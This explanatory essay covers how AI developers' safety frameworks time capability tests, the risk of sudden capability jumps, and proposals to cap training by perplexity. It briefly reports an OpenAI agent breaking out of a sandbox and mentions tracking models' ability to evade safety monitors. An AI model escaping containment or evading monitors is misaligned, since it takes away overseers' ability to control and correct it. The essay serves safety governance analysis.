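The margin also applies to the quantity that doubles, not to the success rate. On a single task, the success rate can rise much more steeply than the time horizon. If β = 4 in METR's formula and the dangerous level is a 50 percent success rate, the success rate at the alarm level is 1/(1 + 2.8⁴), or about 1.5 percent. A tester would see no successes in ten attempts 86 percent of the time, and none in 100 attempts 21 percent of the time. So even if ability grows continuously, tasks at the dangerous level of difficulty may give no warning, and the developer also needs easier ones.

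### When there is no partial skill

After 100 failures in a row, a model's true success rate may still be as high as about 3 percent. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An attacker with a 3 percent success rate and 30 tries would succeed at least once about 60 percent of the time. The 3 percent limit applies to attackers only if they have no better prompts or tools than the tester.

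The bound doesn't cover the next model. If a model either has a skill or lacks it, an alarm set at a third of the dangerous level gives no early warning, because no model has a third of the skill. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the "unexpected capabilities problem" as one of three reasons for regulating the most capable models. The problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably, and a developer may fail to notice them before or after release. The paper's argument doesn't require stage transitions, since users can also bring out an ability in a released model with new prompts and tools.

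In place of a partial score, evaluators can test the component skills of a hazardous task separately and raise the alarm when a model has most of them. This requires experts to break the task down and a new test for each part. The method can fail because models sometimes learn a composite task before one of its components, as Liu and colleagues found.

Measures of a model's internal state can change before its behaviour does, as they did before grokking. They need little computing time but a lot of research, because the mechanisms researchers have worked out so far, such as the one for modular addition, are far simpler than whatever a model uses to break into a company network.

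Testing copies of a model saved during training can reveal a jump weeks before release, though it doesn't predict one. If 50 copies are saved over a four-month training run, they are about two and a half days apart. Ten attempts with each copy would cost $84,000 at $168 an attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on AISI's hardest range. But partly trained copies usually haven't had the later training that teaches a model to use tools, and they may fail for that reason alone. Fine-tuning each copy to use tools before testing it would add to the cost.

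A warning before release may also come too late, because models can do damage while still inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because one of its agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

Developers can also repeat small training runs with different random seeds. If each run has a 20 percent chance of acquiring the skill, as in the earlier example, 14 runs are usually enough for it to appear at least once. If each run uses 1 percent of the compute planned for the large model, together they add 14 percent to that compute. Small runs can't warn developers about a skill that requires a larger network than any of them uses.

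### Smooth ability, sudden harm

Harm can begin suddenly even if ability grows smoothly and tests measure it perfectly. Suppose each attempt to break into a network costs an attacker $400 and each success brings in $20,000. The attacker loses money on average if the success rate is below 2 percent. If the rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, an expected loss of $200,000 on 1,000 attempts becomes an expected gain of $200,000, so an attacker who had no reason to try now has reason to try as often as possible.

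The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends on how many times an attacker can fail without being caught. An attacker who can try 1,000 times unnoticed has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if the model succeeds in only 0.3 percent of attempts. An attacker who would be caught after one failure needs a far more reliable model. To show that a model's success rate is below 0.3 percent, a tester needs about 1,000 attempts without a success.

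The dangerous level can also change while the model stays the same. If the cost of an attempt halves, the attacker in the example breaks even at a success rate of 1 percent instead of 2, and a model that was harmless in this respect at release can become worth using.

The safety margin still works here because a model's ability passes through the levels below the dangerous one. But the dangerous level is unlikely to fall on a round benchmark number, so developers have to calculate it from what attackers pay, gain and risk, and recalculate it after release.

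### What the safety frameworks assume about growth

The largest developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

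The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also called for an informal forecast of how far test results might improve before the next round. The company could release a model without stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This safety margin is useful only if models pass through the levels in between.

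If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. Building safeguards for another three months brings the total to about ten, during which ability could grow almost sixfold if it doubles every four months. The six-month rule would reduce this growth to a little under fivefold. A developer on that schedule needs to trigger a warning at about a fifth of the dangerous level.

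In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer clearly rule this out. Acting on doubt in this way costs money and leads to some requests being wrongly refused, but it protects against measurement error and weak elicitation. It offers less protection against a jump, because a skill that tests convincingly rule out in one model may be present in the next.

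Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, partly because it had become hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and is built around a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. When Anthropic introduced the reports, it planned one every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the margin calculation. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds that should flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Under the 2025 version, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version ties tests mainly to planned releases and large gains in capability, and requires safeguards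 during development for models that reach the highest threshold.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life and account for the computing resources available when people use it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a series of lighter tests at chosen trigger points, followed by a full assessment before release. Developers also have to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this keeps them from deciding at the last moment what is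 acceptable.

The chapter calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. It also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and to justify the estimate. Such an estimate is useful on the continuous view, but on the discrete view an honest one may be a very wide range of dates.

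| Framework | When tests take place | Allowance for growth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Distance from the threshold, plus an informal forecast | Models pass through intermediate levels |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk reports, at first planned every three to six months | Outside review and a safety roadmap | Less about the shape of growth |
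| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before planned releases and after large gains | Safeguards during development for the highest threshold | Tests can catch a dangerous ability before release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regularly, and more often if progress speeds up | An alert threshold below the dangerous level | Growth between tests stays within the buffer |
| EU code, July 2025 | At chosen trigger points and before release | A safety margin and estimated dates for the next tier | Developers can define the dangerous tiers in advance |

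Rules that rely on training compute can also miss advanced models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that governments have largely assumed that more advanced abilities come from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, while companies are turning to other methods. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A test that starts only above that figure would have missed them.

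### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't require anyone to name the dangerous ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, which they calculate from the loss, to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published the company's figures. GPT-4o has a log-perplexity (the same thing as its loss) of about 0.90, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent for the correct next token. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, that probability is 50 percent.

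Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

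Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before anyone passes the next threshold. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, they did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

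Perplexity is useful for early warning because it falls smoothly and developers already measure it. Du and colleagues also found that some test scores begin to rise only when loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls below a certain level. A limit set above that level would halt training before the model acquired the ability, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

The rate of change still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.2, about the distance from GPT-4o to the range that Pachocki singled out, takes nine years at the old rate and 15 months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this acceleration may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity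 As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but argued that it works poorly as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set between GPT-4.5's loss and that of the other three models would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

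The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's other two objections, which concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Companies might also shift to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

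Loss per token also needs adjusting when comparing companies, because their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 120 on a passage, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word and would therefore seem closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

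Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among 19 open reasoning models, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

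The loss can also miss a skill that a model learns in pretraining. Suppose a hazardous skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.000005. At OpenAI's recent rate, the average falls that much every 17 minutes, so no measurement of it could single out this skill, whether the model learned it in a jump or gradually. OpenAI also measures perplexity on its own computer code, which is not an obvious test for knowledge of viruses, although Ivanov found that perplexities on code and on web text correlate strongly.

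A limit on average loss can therefore delay unknown skills, but it doesn't show which ones a model has already acquired. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Kaplan would track three things besides loss: general capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would register o3's progress, but a general capability index is also an average, so it doesn't show which skills a model has either. If the ability to evade monitors jumps, a test can detect it too late.

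### False alarms and misses

If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth using when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L. A safeguard that costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage is worth using if the probability is above 0.1 percent. A delay that costs $100 million and would prevent the same damage is worth it only if the probability is above 10 percent. Weak evidence can therefore justify more tests and tighter access without justifying a delay.

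Pauses are expensive, and repeated false alarms would make companies less willing to accept them. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improving AI.

Combining several signs can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that component skills, internal measures, tests of saved copies and small training runs each detect 80 percent of real dangers and each give a false alarm 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

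| Rule for sounding the alarm | Real dangers detected | False alarms when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 99.8% | 59% |
| At least two signs | 97% | 18% |
| All four signs | 41% | 0.2% |

A developer could run more tests after one sign appears and add safeguards after two. But the signs' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, all four signs will probably miss a hazardous skill that nobody has thought of.

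Preparing safeguards before a model reaches a threshold is worthwhile on every view. It lets developers act on a later alarm if capabilities grow continuously, and it limits the damage if capabilities jump. Safeguards also help if falling prices make an existing model dangerous, as does retesting released models with newer tools and larger budgets. Saving copies of a model often during training costs little more than storage and lets testers go back to look for intermediate levels of skill. Releasing a new model to a small group of users first limits the harm if testing missed a dangerous capability, but only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once its parameters are public.

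A waiting period would help too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies not use their most advanced internal models for AI research for a set number of days after training. Testers would then have time with the finished model before the company relies on it, whether its abilities arose suddenly or gradually. Kaplan would also place outside auditors inside the companies, since nobody else can check measurements on unreleased models. But a waiting period protects only against the dangers that testers look for and can bring out in the time they have.
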